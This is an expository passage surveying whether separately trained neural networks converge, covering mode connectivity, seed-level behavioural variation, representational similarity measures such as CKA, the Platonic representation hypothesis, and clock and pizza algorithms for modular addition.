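$$\max_{0\le\lambda\le1} L\big((1-\lambda)\theta_A+\lambda\theta_B\big)-\tfrac12\big(L(\theta_A)+L(\theta_B)\big).$$

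A barrier near zero means that every mixture along the line, including the equal average, performs about as well as the original networks. Researchers call this linear mode connectivity.

Ainsworth and colleagues matched units by their activities, much as Li and colleagues had, or directly by their weights. Matching by weights requires no data, but reordering one layer's units also rearranges the next layer's incoming weights, so the layers can't be matched independently. Finding the best order for all layers at once is intractable in general. Their weight-based method therefore improves the order of one layer's units at a time, holding the other layers fixed, until no layer changes. This usually takes a few seconds to a few minutes.

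The method removed the barrier between two ResNets (a common network design) trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images. On ImageNet, it only lowered the barrier. For simpler networks, the barrier was high at the start of training and fell gradually, so the correspondence comes from training.

Ainsworth and colleagues constructed two good solutions that no reordering of units can connect, though ordinary training would not have produced them. Networks A and B are a smaller example. Averaging their weights, given earlier, produces a network that gets two of the four XOR inputs wrong, whichever way one orders B's units.

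But a high barrier doesn't prove that two networks work differently. In the first hidden layer, each unit of the averaged network receives exactly the average of its two counterparts' inputs. If those inputs have equal variance and a correlation of only 0.5, their average has three quarters of that variance, and the next layer gets a weaker signal than its weights are suited to. *Model Merging* notes that this kind of mismatch in activity can keep barriers high even after good alignment.

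Most methods also align only two networks at a time, whereas universality is a claim about many networks. Ainsworth and colleagues proposed an extension that repeatedly aligns each network with the average of the others. *Robustness and Regularization in Hierarchical Re-Basin* (2025) argues that this average is a poor target because the average of networks that are not yet aligned usually performs badly. The paper recommends merging the networks in pairs, then merging the results.

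Reordering units alone does little to lower the barrier between transformers. Li and Shen (2026), in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, measured a barrier of 6.28 between two separately trained copies of Pythia-160M. Matching by weights reduced it only to 6.04, even though their version of the method also allowed rotations and other changes that don't change the function a transformer computes. For Pythia models with 410 million and 1 billion parameters, it raised the barrier slightly.

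Training the transformations to lower the loss of the mixtures helped much more. The method of *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025), which does this for one of the two networks, lowered the Pythia-160M barrier to 0.39. Li and Shen transformed both networks and reached 0.18. The barrier stayed low for Pythia models of up to 6.9 billion parameters but was much higher for OLMo-7B, a model of similar size from another family. Li and Shen suspect that the training data, the starting weights or the course of training matter as well as size.

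It is hard to infer much about single units from these low barriers. Every transformation leaves both networks' functions unchanged, so the networks must already have had something in common for the mixtures to work. But only about 1% of the neurons in Pythia-160M met Gurnee and colleagues' standard for universality. Apparently, two networks can be compatible enough to average without having many closely matching units.

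### Equal scores, different behaviour

The four image networks that Li and colleagues trained each got about 58.7% of the test images right, but not necessarily the same ones. Two networks with this accuracy could in principle differ on up to 82.6% of the images, with one right and the other wrong.

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a Feather Do Not Generalize Together*, showed that nearly equal scores can be misleading. They took BERT, a language model Google had already trained on a large amount of text, and trained it further 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The runs differed only in the order of the examples and the starting weights of the small added output layer. All 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on the standard test.

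McCoy and colleagues then tested the 100 models on sentences designed to expose a shortcut. "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctor", but a model that relies on shared words will predict that it does. Accuracy on examples of this type ranged from 0% to 66.2%. The shortcut seldom gives a wrong answer on the training examples, so a model can score well on the standard test with or without it. All the models started from the same BERT weights, so small differences late in training were enough to produce this spread.

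Image networks can also behave differently on ordinary new images. Fung, Murty and Rahnev (2025), in *Large behavioral differences among deep neural networks that share the same architecture*, used three tasks that people had also done: naming objects (36 people), recognising digits (60) and judging the orientation of a striped pattern (20). For each task and architecture, they trained as many networks as there were people, varying only the starting weights. The networks reached similar overall accuracy. Fung and colleagues compared the networks' accuracy, confidence, response bias and reaction time image by image, and found that the average correlation between two networks ranged from 0.203 to 0.836, depending on the measure. As with people, some networks were reliably better than others or had consistent biases. The conference abstract gives no correlations between pairs of people, so it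 does not show that networks differ as much as people do.

For a language model, the usual test score is itself an average, and it can hide differences on the test text. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the probabilities that Pythia models from five seeds gave to every possible next token. Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

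$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_s p(s)\log\frac{p(s)}{q(s)},$$

which is zero when two models give identical probabilities and grows as they differ.

Up to about step 256 of training, the models became more alike because they were all learning how common each word is. Between about steps 256 and 2,000, they began to use the context and rapidly became less alike, although their loss kept falling. For example, suppose two words are equally likely to come next, and two models at first give each word a probability of 0.1. Later, one model gives them 0.6 and 0.3, and the other gives them 0.3 and 0.6. The average loss of both models has fallen by the same amount, but their predictions now differ.

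After step 2,000, the larger models slowly became more alike again. The smallest models barely did, and they ended training about as far apart as they had started. The models agreed most on frequent words and on function words such as "the" and "of". On rare words, they were further apart at the end of training than at the start. The largest model in this comparison had only 410 million parameters and the test text only 4,662 tokens, so it is uncertain how closely much larger models would converge.

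### What "the same task" has to include

The BERT models had the same training examples and reached about the same score, which is usually enough for people to say that networks learned the same task. Yet some of them must have relied on the shortcut far more than others. We can expect networks to share a rule only if the task includes enough cases where a different rule would give a wrong answer.

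Separately trained networks also have less room to differ when more of their output has to be right. Two classifiers with the same accuracy can make different mistakes, but Fehlauer and colleagues point out that two language models that both predicted the true probability of every token would have to make identical predictions. Real models come closest to this for common words, which appear most often in training, so we should expect more shared structure for those words than for rare ones.

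Two networks can agree on every output and still differ internally, as networks A and B do on XOR. Size matters because small networks can't represent everything useful, and what they leave out may depend on the seed. The training method can matter too. *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity* (2026) shows that in narrow networks, the weight settings with zero loss can form regions separated by a barrier. Different optimisers (the rules that turn errors into weight changes) can then lead to different regions, even with the same data and architecture.

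Shared training history also strongly affects how much networks differ. *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026) notes that if two runs share an early part of their training and then separate, the resulting networks can often be averaged without reordering their units. Similarity between such networks is weaker evidence that the task favours a particular solution, because the similarity may come from the shared training.

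The five GPT-2 models did not have this advantage, but they shared the same architecture, data and training method. Even so, only a few percent of their neurons closely matched. If the models share much more, it must be in groups of units or whole layers, where a one-to-one comparison would miss it.

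## Do separately trained networks group their inputs in the same way?

Sejnowski and Rosenberg compared whole layers through their trees of clusters. Later researchers directly compared the distances between a layer's activation vectors for different inputs. The pattern of these distances is called the layer's representational geometry. In image classifiers that differ only in their random seed, the pattern of distances between category averages is much the same, but the pattern for individual images is less similar.

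### Turning distances into a score

The basic method is to run the same inputs through both networks, calculate the distance between the activation vectors for every pair of inputs in each network, and correlate the two lists of distances. With m inputs, each list has m(m − 1)/2 entries. Laakso and Cottrell (1998), in *How Can I Know What You Think?*, proposed this method for comparing neural networks. Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini (2008), in *Representational Similarity Analysis*, introduced the same kind of comparison to neuroscience, where it's hard to say which unit of a model should correspond to which channel of a brain recording.

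The four XOR inputs make six pairs. The distances between their hidden states in networks A and B are:

| Pair of inputs | Distance in A | Distance in B |
|---|---|---|
| 00 and 01 | 1 | 1 |
| 00 and 10 | 1 | 1 |
| 00 and 11 | 1.41 | 0 |
| 01 and 10 | 0 | 1.41 |
| 01 and 11 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 and 11 | 1 | 1 |

The correlation between the two columns is about −0.79. The pair of inputs that A puts furthest apart is the pair that B represents identically, and vice versa. So two networks can compute the same function with very different geometries.

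Reordering A's units or inverting one of them leaves every distance unchanged, so Bland's 16 solutions have only two distinct geometries. The two layers also don't need to be the same size. If we give A a second copy of each hidden unit and halve the outgoing weights, every distance grows by a factor of √2, so the new distances have a correlation of exactly 1 with the original ones.

The points in A and B form the same shape, a right-angled triangle with two inputs at the right angle. The triangles differ only in which inputs are at each corner. The method can distinguish the networks only because we know which input produced each point.

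Many recent studies use linear centred kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith and colleagues introduced in 2019. It starts from the inner products between activation vectors. If X has one row for each of the m inputs, K = XXᵀ holds all the inner products, and K̄ = HKH, with H = I − 11ᵀ/m, holds them after we move the average activation vector to the origin. The formula, as given by Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, is

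$$\mathrm{CKA}(K_A,K_B)=\frac{\langle \bar K_A,\bar K_B\rangle_F}{\lVert \bar K_A\rVert_F\,\lVert \bar K_B\rVert_F}.$$

The numerator is the sum of the products of matching entries in the two tables, and the denominator scales the result to lie between 0 and 1. Shifting, rotating, reflecting or uniformly scaling all of one network's points doesn't change the score. Stretching them along one direction does, even if the next layer's weights compensate, so a low CKA may be due only to relabelling.

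A CKA score is also hard to interpret without knowing what chance would produce. Networks A and B score 0.20, the lowest score that any assignment of B's four points to the four inputs could give. A random assignment would score 0.6 on average, so 0.20 is not evidence of even a weak similarity.

### Colour networks and the dispute about meaning

Laakso and Cottrell developed their method in response to an argument about meaning. Paul Churchland had proposed that what a state of a network means depends on its position in state space, so that two concepts are similar if their points lie close together. In 1992, Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore objected that this gives no way to compare the concepts of two different people. To say that your concept of a dog and mine have similar positions, we would first have to know that we have the same state space. Its dimensions would then have to mean the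 same in both of us, but sameness of meaning is what the theory was supposed to explain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also stresses a practical side of the objection, that brains presumably differ in how many neurons they have and how these connect.

Laakso and Cottrell replied that we don't need to match the dimensions. They argued that points in two state spaces represent the same thing if they stand in the same distance relations to the other points in their own space. They accepted Fodor and Lepore's premise that the meaning of each state depends on its relations to the others, but thought we could compare those relations between two systems.

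To test the idea, they trained small networks to sort 627 colour samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. Each sample was a set of measurements of light intensity across the visible spectrum. They coded the samples in four ways, as if for four species with different eyes:

- The "real" code gave each of 12 intensities as a number between 0 and 1.
- The binary code wrote each intensity as eight binary digits.
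- The Gaussian code spread each intensity over five units with overlapping ranges.
- The sequential code gave only the sample's position in the list, from 001 to 627. The list was in order of colour, so even this code carried some information about the category.

For each code, they trained five networks with three hidden units each, starting from different random weights. Distances in networks with the same code had correlations above 0.87. Between networks with different codes, correlations were above 0.8 among the first three codes and somewhat lower when one network had the sequential code.

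In a second experiment, Laakso and Cottrell varied the number of hidden units from 1 to 10. Networks with only one or two hidden units failed to learn the task. Among the rest, networks with the same code agreed closely, with an average correlation of 0.934 for both the real and the sequential code. Hidden distances correlated with input distances at only 0.232 and 0.333, so the hidden layers were not just copying the arrangement of their inputs. Between networks with different codes, the correlation was only about 0.3. Laakso and Cottrell thought the most likely reason was that they had trained these networks for less time.

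Most of the agreement between networks could come from the fact that they separate the same five colours, which they had to do to solve the task. Suppose that two networks each pull the five colours into five tight clusters and put each cluster at a randomly chosen corner of the cube defined by their three hidden units. Distances within a colour are then near zero in both networks, and distances between colours are large in both. This is enough for a correlation of about 0.8, even if the two arrangements of clusters are unrelated. The agreement across codes is also limited evidence, because the real and Gaussian codes already had almost the same input distances. The sequential code was the only one that differed greatly from the others, and it gave the lowest correlations.

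In 1998, Churchland used Laakso and Cottrell's work to answer the first objection, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy accepts that he succeeded. We can define similarity between networks with quite different structures. Fodor and Lepore's second objection was that similarity, however we measure it, can't do everything a theory of meaning has to do. Such a theory should derive the conditions under which a sentence is true from the meanings of its parts, and it's unclear how similarity alone could determine what a word refers to. Most connectionists who favour similarity-based accounts reject at least part of this demand.

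The distances among the points in network A are the same as those in network B if we ignore which inputs produced them, so distances alone cannot determine what any point represents. Laakso and Cottrell avoid this problem by labelling each point with its input, but then identifying what a point represents relies partly on information from outside the state space.

In 2003, Calvo Garzón raised a further problem, about collateral information. Two people know very different things about their grandmothers, including their names, ages and characters. If everything we know about something shapes our concept of it, the activation patterns for "grandmother" in their brains will be far apart, although both surely have the concept. This problem didn't arise for the colour networks, which had all learned from the same samples.

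### Categories agree better than individual images

Mehrer, Spoerer and colleagues (2020), in *Individual differences among deep neural network models*, applied the distance method to larger networks that differed only in their random starting weights. They trained ten copies of each of two convolutional networks to sort the photographs of CIFAR-10 into ten categories. Copies of the same design were about equally accurate (84.4% to 85.9% for one design and 77.6% to 78.95% for the other). They then showed the networks 1,000 test images, which gave 499,500 distances between pairs of images for every layer of every network.

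Their measure, representational consistency, is the square of the correlation between two networks' distances. The copies were very similar in the first layer, but consistency fell with depth, to 44% in one design and 71% in the other. Among ten copies of AlexNet, a larger network trained on ImageNet, consistency fell to 62% in one late layer and rose back to 84% in the layer before the output. A consistency of 44% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.67, and Laakso and Cottrell's correlation of 0.934 corresponds to a consistency of 87%. Changing only the starting weights reduced consistency about as much as training the networks on entirely different photographs of the same ten categories.

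Most of the disagreement was within categories. When Mehrer and colleagues averaged the activation vectors of the 100 images in each category and compared only the distances between the ten averages, consistency in the final layer of the first design rose from 44% to 88%. With straight-line distances instead of their usual correlation-based measure, it rose from 74% to 95%. Averaging should raise consistency somewhat by reducing noise, but consistency was significantly lower when they averaged randomly chosen groups of images.

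They suggest that training forces a network to separate the categories but does little to constrain where each image lies within its category. Consistent with this, the networks differed most in the layers that separated the categories best.

The NETtalk trees also show only averages for each letter-to-sound correspondence, so trees from different networks could match closely even if the networks arranged the individual occurrences differently. Such differences would not undermine Shea's account of clusters, which requires the networks to share groupings but not exact positions. But an explanation that depended on an input's exact position within its cluster would often apply to only one of the networks.

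### Do larger models converge?

Huh and colleagues made a much broader claim in 2024, the Platonic representation hypothesis. They proposed that as networks become more capable, their representations converge towards a common statistical model of reality, even if the networks have different designs, objectives and kinds of data. Much of the evidence came from comparing vision models with language models. Researchers give images to a vision model and their captions to a language model, then check whether images with similar representations in the vision model have captions with similar representations in the language model.

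The main measure was the overlap between nearest neighbours. For each of m inputs, one finds the k closest other inputs in each model and counts how many are on both lists:

$$\text{overlap}=\frac{1}{mk}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\left|N_k^A(i)\cap N_k^B(i)\right| ,$$

where N_k^A(i) is the set of input i's k nearest neighbours in model A. More capable language models had a higher overlap with vision models, and their CKA scores rose too.

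Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that larger models would get higher CKA scores even if they had nothing in common. One reason is that the expected CKA between unrelated activation vectors grows roughly as d/n, where d is the number of units and n is the number of inputs. In these experiments, d/n went as high as 8. Researchers also usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match, so deeper models have more chances to produce a high score by luck. Nearest-neighbour overlap is much less affected by width. Its chance level for k neighbours is k/(n − 1), which is about 1% for 10 neighbours among 1,024 inputs, however wide the model is.

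To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues repeatedly shuffled the inputs of one model, so that images no longer went with their own captions, and recalculated the score each time. If τ is a threshold that shuffled scores seldom exceed, the calibrated score is

$$s_{\text{cal}}=\max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\right).$$

A raw score of 0.5 with a threshold of 0.4 would become about 0.17. When the reported score is the best match over all layers, they also take the best match for each shuffle.

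They repeated the original experiment with 1,024 image–caption pairs and 204 pairs of models. Calibration lowered the correlation between CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45, but the correlation for nearest-neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. They concluded that models converge on which inputs are neighbours but not on the distances between them, and called this the Aristotelian representation hypothesis.

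Shi and colleagues think the negative half of this conclusion is premature. When the reported score is the best match over many layers, its chance level rises with the number of dimensions that a model effectively uses, so calibration can lower the scores of larger models more. In one family of language models, calibration changed the trend of CKA with model size from positive (0.68) to strongly negative (−0.85). When Shi and colleagues instead compared fixed layers, either halfway through the language model or at its end, calibration did not change the trend's sign. It is therefore still unclear whether the overall geometry converges.

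Even the neighbour result depends on the number of inputs. Koepke and colleagues found in *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) that the overlap collapses on larger sets of inputs if k stays the same, and inferred that models share only coarse structure. Shi and colleagues attribute at least part of the collapse to keeping k fixed. Ten neighbours are the closest 1% of about 1,000 inputs but the closest 0.01% of 100,000, so the larger set tests much finer distinctions. When Shi and colleagues increased k in proportion to the number of inputs, the overlap was nearly stable.

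*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) points out that neighbour overlap and CKA differ in more than scale, because neighbour lists depend only on the order of the distances between inputs, while CKA depends on their sizes. The paper therefore looked for larger-scale structure that doesn't depend on exact distances. It used the minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects all the inputs, and found convergence there too. But every such tree links each input to its nearest neighbour. Shi and colleagues found that these links made up about 88% of those that vision and language models shared, so the tree result mostly repeats the neighbour result.

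Gröger and colleagues report that networks agree about close neighbours, whereas Mehrer and colleagues report that they disagree within categories. The two results are probably compatible. Among 1,024 varied images, an image's ten nearest neighbours may be no more similar to it than two photographs of the same CIFAR-10 category are to each other. Two networks can also agree on which images are close without agreeing on exactly how close they are.

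These studies also compared models that differ in design and data, rather than one model trained from different seeds, so they test a broader universality claim. The models may also agree for reasons other than describing the same world. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects that without a criterion for what a representation is about, researchers testing the Platonic hypothesis could mistake spurious correlation for shared representation. This is close to Fodor and Lepore's second objection.

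### The same features in rotated coordinates?

If one network's state space were a rotated version of another's, every distance would match, and CKA would be exactly 1. But the networks might still have no matching units, because each unit in one could be a mixture of many units in the other. McCann (2026) claims in *Polymorphism Is Rotation* that separately trained transformers are related in roughly this way.

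McCann's main evidence comes from sparse autoencoders, small additional networks that researchers use to look for features. The encoder represents an activation vector as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary of directions, and the decoder adds those directions up to reconstruct the vector. McCann trained a sparse autoencoder on the activations of one copy of Pythia-70m and applied it to copies with eight other seeds. At most internal layers, the reconstruction was worse than always guessing the average activation vector.

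He then looked for the rotation that would best align the two models' activations. If the matrices A₀ and A_N hold the two models' centred activation vectors for the same text, this rotation is

$$R=\arg\min_{O}\ \lVert A_N O-A_0\rVert_F ,$$

where O ranges over all rotations and reflections. After this single correction, the first model's autoencoder explained 85% to 99% of the variance in the other models' activations.

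The rotations looked random. The squared distance between a rotation R and the identity matrix is 2d − 2 tr R, where d is the number of dimensions and tr R is the sum of R's diagonal entries. For a random rotation, tr R is close to zero, so in 512 dimensions the distance should be about √1024 = 32. McCann measured an average of 31.99.

This is good evidence that the coordinates differ, but much weaker evidence that the features are the same. In a smaller transformer that McCann trained to match brackets, an autoencoder also explained 94% to 98% of the variance in random noise with the same mean and covariance as the real activations. An autoencoder can apparently reconstruct vectors well even when they contain none of the model's features, as long as they vary in the same directions and by the same amounts as the real activations.

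In a more direct test, McCann checked whether each feature becomes active on the same pieces of text in both models. In Pythia-70m, the average correlation was close to zero before the rotation. After it, the average was between 0.25 and 0.44, and only 15% to 51% of features had a correlation above 0.5, depending on the layer. So the rotation recovers part of what the models share, but many features still have no close match.

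Another of McCann's results is hard to reconcile with random rotations. He also trained a separate autoencoder for each seed and compared their dictionaries without rotating anything. At the intermediate layers, almost every direction had a close counterpart in the other dictionary, with an average cosine above 0.9 (a cosine of 1 means the same direction). But a random rotation in 512 dimensions turns most directions almost perpendicular to where they were, and even the best match among several thousand would typically have a cosine of only about 0.2. McCann explains that the decoders match and only the encoders read from rotated coordinates, but this doesn't seem to resolve the conflict. The dictionaries may match because the autoencoders started from the same random weights and kept some resemblance to them.

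The largest model he tested has about 71 million parameters, and he says the claim still needs testing on models with 10 billion or more.

### What a similar geometry can come from

Thornton argued in *The Worrying Statistics of Connectionist Representation* (1994) that clusters may reflect the training data more than the network. His main example was a network by Jeffrey Elman that learned to predict the next word in simple sentences. Its hidden activity grouped words by grammatical category and meaning, although nobody had given it these categories. But Steven Finch and Nick Chater obtained similar groups without a neural network. They counted how often other words appeared within two places of each common word in a large collection of online discussion group messages, then clustered the common words by those counts.

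Thornton seems right that the data can explain why such clusters form, but, as with NETtalk, this doesn't rule out that the trained network uses them. A network that predicts words has to use statistics about neighbouring words, and grouping words that appear in similar contexts is one way to do it. Finding out whether later layers use the groups requires a separate test. Thornton thought his conclusion would be less worrying if natural categories in general rest on statistical regularities.

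The inputs and the architecture can also produce a high score without any learning. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports an average CKA of 0.864 between language models with random weights and 0.612 between trained ones. An untrained network probably preserves some of the similarity between its inputs, and two networks of similar design would do this in similar ways. Shuffling the inputs does not correct for this, because it only tests whether two sets of activations are related at all. Comparing trained networks with untrained ones is a stricter control, but its results vary. According to Mehrer and colleagues, Kornblith's team found that trained image networks were more similar to one another than random ones were.

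Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022), in *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, showed that the similarity structures of two systems can match almost perfectly even when their mechanisms differ. They imagined birds, dogs, aeroplanes and bicycles as points on a plane, with one coordinate for each of two features. One system transformed the points so that their similarity depended on the straight-line distance between them. In the other, similarity depended only on the angle between the points as seen from the origin. For birds and bicycles, the two geometries correlated strongly, because objects that were close together also happened to lie in similar directions from the origin. This was not true for dogs and aeroplanes, so the geometries of the same two systems correlated only weakly.

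The tank photographs would have had the same effect. A network that had learned to recognise tanks and one that had learned to recognise morning light would both have put the original tank pictures in one cluster and the rest in another, so the distances between pictures in one network would have correlated almost perfectly with those in the other.

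## Do separately trained networks use the same algorithm?

Representational geometry doesn't describe how a network gets from its input to its answer. To find out whether two networks share an algorithm, researchers must identify the intermediate results each one computes. They have done this most thoroughly for addition modulo p. Small networks that learn this task from different seeds often follow one template with different details, but researchers disagree about how much the template should include.

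### Adding numbers on a circle

Addition modulo p keeps only the remainder after division by p. On a clock, which adds modulo 12, three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock because 13 leaves a remainder of 1. There are only p² pairs of numbers to add, so researchers can test two networks on every pair and be sure whether they compute the same function.

*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) shows how a small transformer adds modulo 113. The network receives two numbers, a and b, and scores every possible answer c in three steps.

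1. It places each number on a circle. The number a goes to the angle wa, where w = 2πk/p and k is a whole number called the frequency. With k = 1, the numbers from 0 to p − 1 go round the circle once, in order. With k = 2, they go round twice, so neighbours on the circle are no longer consecutive numbers.
2. It combines the coordinates of the two points to get the coordinates of their sum:

$$\cos w(a+b)=\cos wa\cos wb-\sin wa\sin wb,$$
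$$\sin w(a+b)=\sin wa\cos wb+\cos wa\sin wb.$$

3. It compares this sum with every candidate answer, and adds up the results for a few different frequencies:

$$\text{score}(c)=\sum_k \cos\frac{2\pi k(a+b-c)}{p}.$$

For the right answer, a + b − c is a multiple of p, so every cosine is 1. For a wrong answer, the cosines are all below 1 and tend to cancel.

Suppose p = 7, a = 3 and b = 6. The sum is 9, so the right answer is 2. One network uses frequencies 1 and 2, and another uses 1 and 3.

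| Answer c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score with frequencies 1 and 2 | −1.12 | 0.40 | 2.00 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 | −0.28 |
| Score with frequencies 1 and 3 | 0.40 | −0.28 | 2.00 | −0.28 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −1.12 |

Both networks give the right answer a score of 2.00. The next-highest scores go to 1 and 3 in the first network but to 0 and 4 in the second, so noise in the scores would tend to cause different mistakes. The networks share a template (the formula) but use different parameters (the frequencies).

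The two networks also differ in their representational geometry. Measured across all the circles together, the first network places each number closest to the numbers that differ from it by 1, while the second places it closest to those that differ by 2, so the networks are not reordered copies of each other. But replacing each number x with 3x modulo 7 turns the first arrangement into the second, because frequency 1 becomes 3 and frequency 2 becomes 6, which has the same cosines as frequency 1. The points form the same shape with different numbers at the corners, as the hidden states of networks A and B did for XOR.

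One frequency would be enough in principle, but with p = 113 the best wrong answers would score 0.998, barely below the right answer's 1. Nanda and colleagues' main network used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. There are 56 distinct frequencies for this p, and about 3.8 million ways to choose five of them.

The evidence for the formula is strong. The network produces about 1.44 million scores, 113 for each of the 12,769 pairs, and a weighted sum of five cosines accounts for 95% of their variance. For each of 433 of the 512 hidden units, a function of a single frequency explains more than 85% of the variance. Nanda and colleagues also found that removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores raised the loss substantially, while removing everything except the five lowered it by 70%. If the formula only resembled what the network does, removing the rest should have raised the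 loss.

They found broadly the same result with other seeds, depths and values of p. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) lists seven studies, from 2022 to 2025, in which networks that learned modular addition arranged the numbers in a circle. Step 2 is less settled than the other steps. Nanda and colleagues attributed it to the attention and feed-forward layers together, but researchers later disputed how these layers divide the work.

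### The clock and the pizza

In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Zhong, Liu and colleagues named this procedure the clock and described a second one, the pizza. They trained transformers of two designs to add modulo 59. One design used normal attention. In the other, attention always gave both numbers the same weight, so the later layers received only the sum of the two points, or equivalently their average.

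The average of two points on a circle is the midpoint of the straight line between them. If E_a and E_b are the two points, it is

$$\tfrac12(E_a+E_b)=\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\left(\cos\frac{w(a+b)}{2},\ \sin\frac{w(a+b)}{2}\right).$$

All the pairs with the same answer have midpoints on one line through the centre, but the midpoints can be on either side of the centre. The network therefore has to ignore the side and double the angle. Absolute values do both, because |cos t| − |sin t| is roughly cos 2t. The clock algorithm has to multiply coordinates of a by coordinates of b. Absolute values are easier than products for the hidden units in these networks, which turn negative sums into 0, because the outputs of two such units with opposite weights add up to an absolute value.

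For a single frequency, the two procedures score a candidate answer as follows:

$$\text{clock: }\cos w(a+b-c)\qquad\qquad \text{pizza: }\left|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right|\cos w(a+b-c).$$

The extra factor in the pizza algorithm is the midpoint's distance from the centre. With p = 7 and frequencies 1 and 2, the clock algorithm gives the same scores for 3 + 6 as for 1 + 1, since both sums equal 2 modulo 7. The pizza algorithm gives the correct answer a score of 2.00 for 1 + 1 but only 1.12 for 3 + 6, and the answers with the next-highest scores change from 1 and 3 to 5 and 6.

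The pizza algorithm works poorly when the two numbers are on opposite sides of the circle. On a 12-hour dial, the midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, but the first pair sums to 8 and the second to 10. When p is odd, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but some are nearly opposite. Using several circles helps, because numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another.

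Zhong and colleagues used two measures to tell the procedures apart:

- **Gradient symmetricity** compares how the score of an answer responds to small movements of the point for a and of the point for b. It is the average cosine between these two gradients. In a pizza only the sum of the points matters, so the gradients are equal and the measure is 1. In a clock the gradient for a depends on b, and the two generally differ.
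- **Distance irrelevance** looks at the score of the correct answer for each pair. It takes the standard deviation among pairs with the same difference a − b, averages this over all differences, and divides by the standard deviation among all pairs. It is near 0 if the difference determines the score, as in a pizza, and near 1 if the difference has no effect.

| Measure | Constant attention | Normal attention |
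|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetricity | 99.37% | 33.36% |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy with only three circles left | 91.4% | 100% |

When only one circle at a time was kept in the constant-attention network, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the scores, and the clock formula about 75%. So this network doesn't follow the clock formula, although it places the numbers on circles and answers every sum correctly.

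"The Clock and the Pizza" also reports results for networks between the two designs. If M is the normal table of attention weights and J is a table of ones, these networks used αM + (1 − α)J, with α anywhere from 0 to 1. As α increased, the trained networks changed fairly sharply from mostly pizzas to mostly clocks, and wider networks changed at a higher α. Some networks near the boundary may treat some of their circles as clocks and others as pizzas. Which procedure a network used therefore depended mainly on its architecture, whereas the frequencies vary between seeds of the same design.

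Most of the networks were neither clear clocks nor clear pizzas. Among transformers that reached perfect accuracy, only 34.31% of those with one layer passed Zhong and colleagues' test for circular embeddings, and only 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers did. In some of the others, which Zhong and colleagues left for later study, the numbers lay along a line or a more complicated curve. The test was strict and may have rejected some networks that did use circles, because it examined the main directions of variation in the embeddings one at a time, and those directions can mix two circles of the same size.

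### An approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues argued in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) that clocks and pizzas are versions of a single algorithm. Their algorithm is based on the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which lets a calculation modulo n be split into smaller ones if n is a product of numbers with no common factor. For example, if n is 91, which is 7 × 13, the answer might leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. The first remainder narrows the answer to 3, 10, 17 and so on, and the second to 10, 23, 36 and so on. The only number below 91 on both lists is 10. Each list is a coset, which here means the set of all numbers with the same remainder.

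This method isn't available for a prime number such as 7 or 59, which has no smaller factors. McCracken and colleagues propose that networks nevertheless do something similar with looser lists. They start from what they call a simple neuron, a hidden unit whose summed input has the form

$$\cos\frac{2\pi f(a-s_A)}{n}+\cos\frac{2\pi f(b-s_B)}{n},$$

where f is the unit's frequency and s_A and s_B are the values of a and b that it responds to most strongly. Its outgoing weight to the answer c is proportional to cos(2πf(c − s_A − s_B)/n), so it favours answers near s_A + s_B on the circle for frequency f. They call a run of neighbours on such a circle an approximate coset.

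The example with p = 7 shows how approximate cosets can single out an answer. For the sum 3 + 6, the cosine is positive for 1, 2 and 3 at frequency 1, for 2, 5 and 6 at frequency 2, and for 0, 2 and 4 at frequency 3. Any two of these lists share only the right answer, 2. The network adds scores instead of comparing lists, but the effect is similar because a number on every list gets the highest total.

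How many frequencies does this take? Suppose that a wrong answer differs from the right one by d. With m frequencies f₁ to f_m, the right answer leads it by

$$\sum_{l=1}^{m}\left(1-\cos\frac{2\pi f_l d}{n}\right).$$

The lead is small only if the two answers are close together on nearly all the circles. If the frequencies are random, the chance of this falls exponentially as m grows. There are only n − 1 wrong answers, so m needs to grow only in proportion to log n for the right answer to beat all of them comfortably. McCracken and colleagues proved that, with probability at least ρ, the right answer leads every other by more than δm if

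$$m>\frac{2\ln n-2\ln(2-2\rho)}{\ln(\pi/\delta)-1}.$$

For n = 113, this means six random frequencies give at least a 90% chance that the right answer outscores every other answer by more than a tenth of its own score. Doubling n would increase the number of frequencies required by less than one. The exact theorem scales the same way, because n has at most log₂ n prime factors.

McCracken and colleagues tested the account on networks with one to four layers, including ordinary feed-forward networks and both of Zhong and colleagues' transformer designs. They varied the seed, the training settings and n, using primes, powers of 2 and other composite numbers. The number of frequencies closely followed log n. In the feed-forward networks, they could replace every hidden unit's summed input with fitted sine waves in a and b and keep 100% accuracy. In the transformers this worked for the first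 layer, but later layers also needed waves in a + b. With n = 66, where some frequencies give exact cosets, every architecture used those frequencies more often than others.

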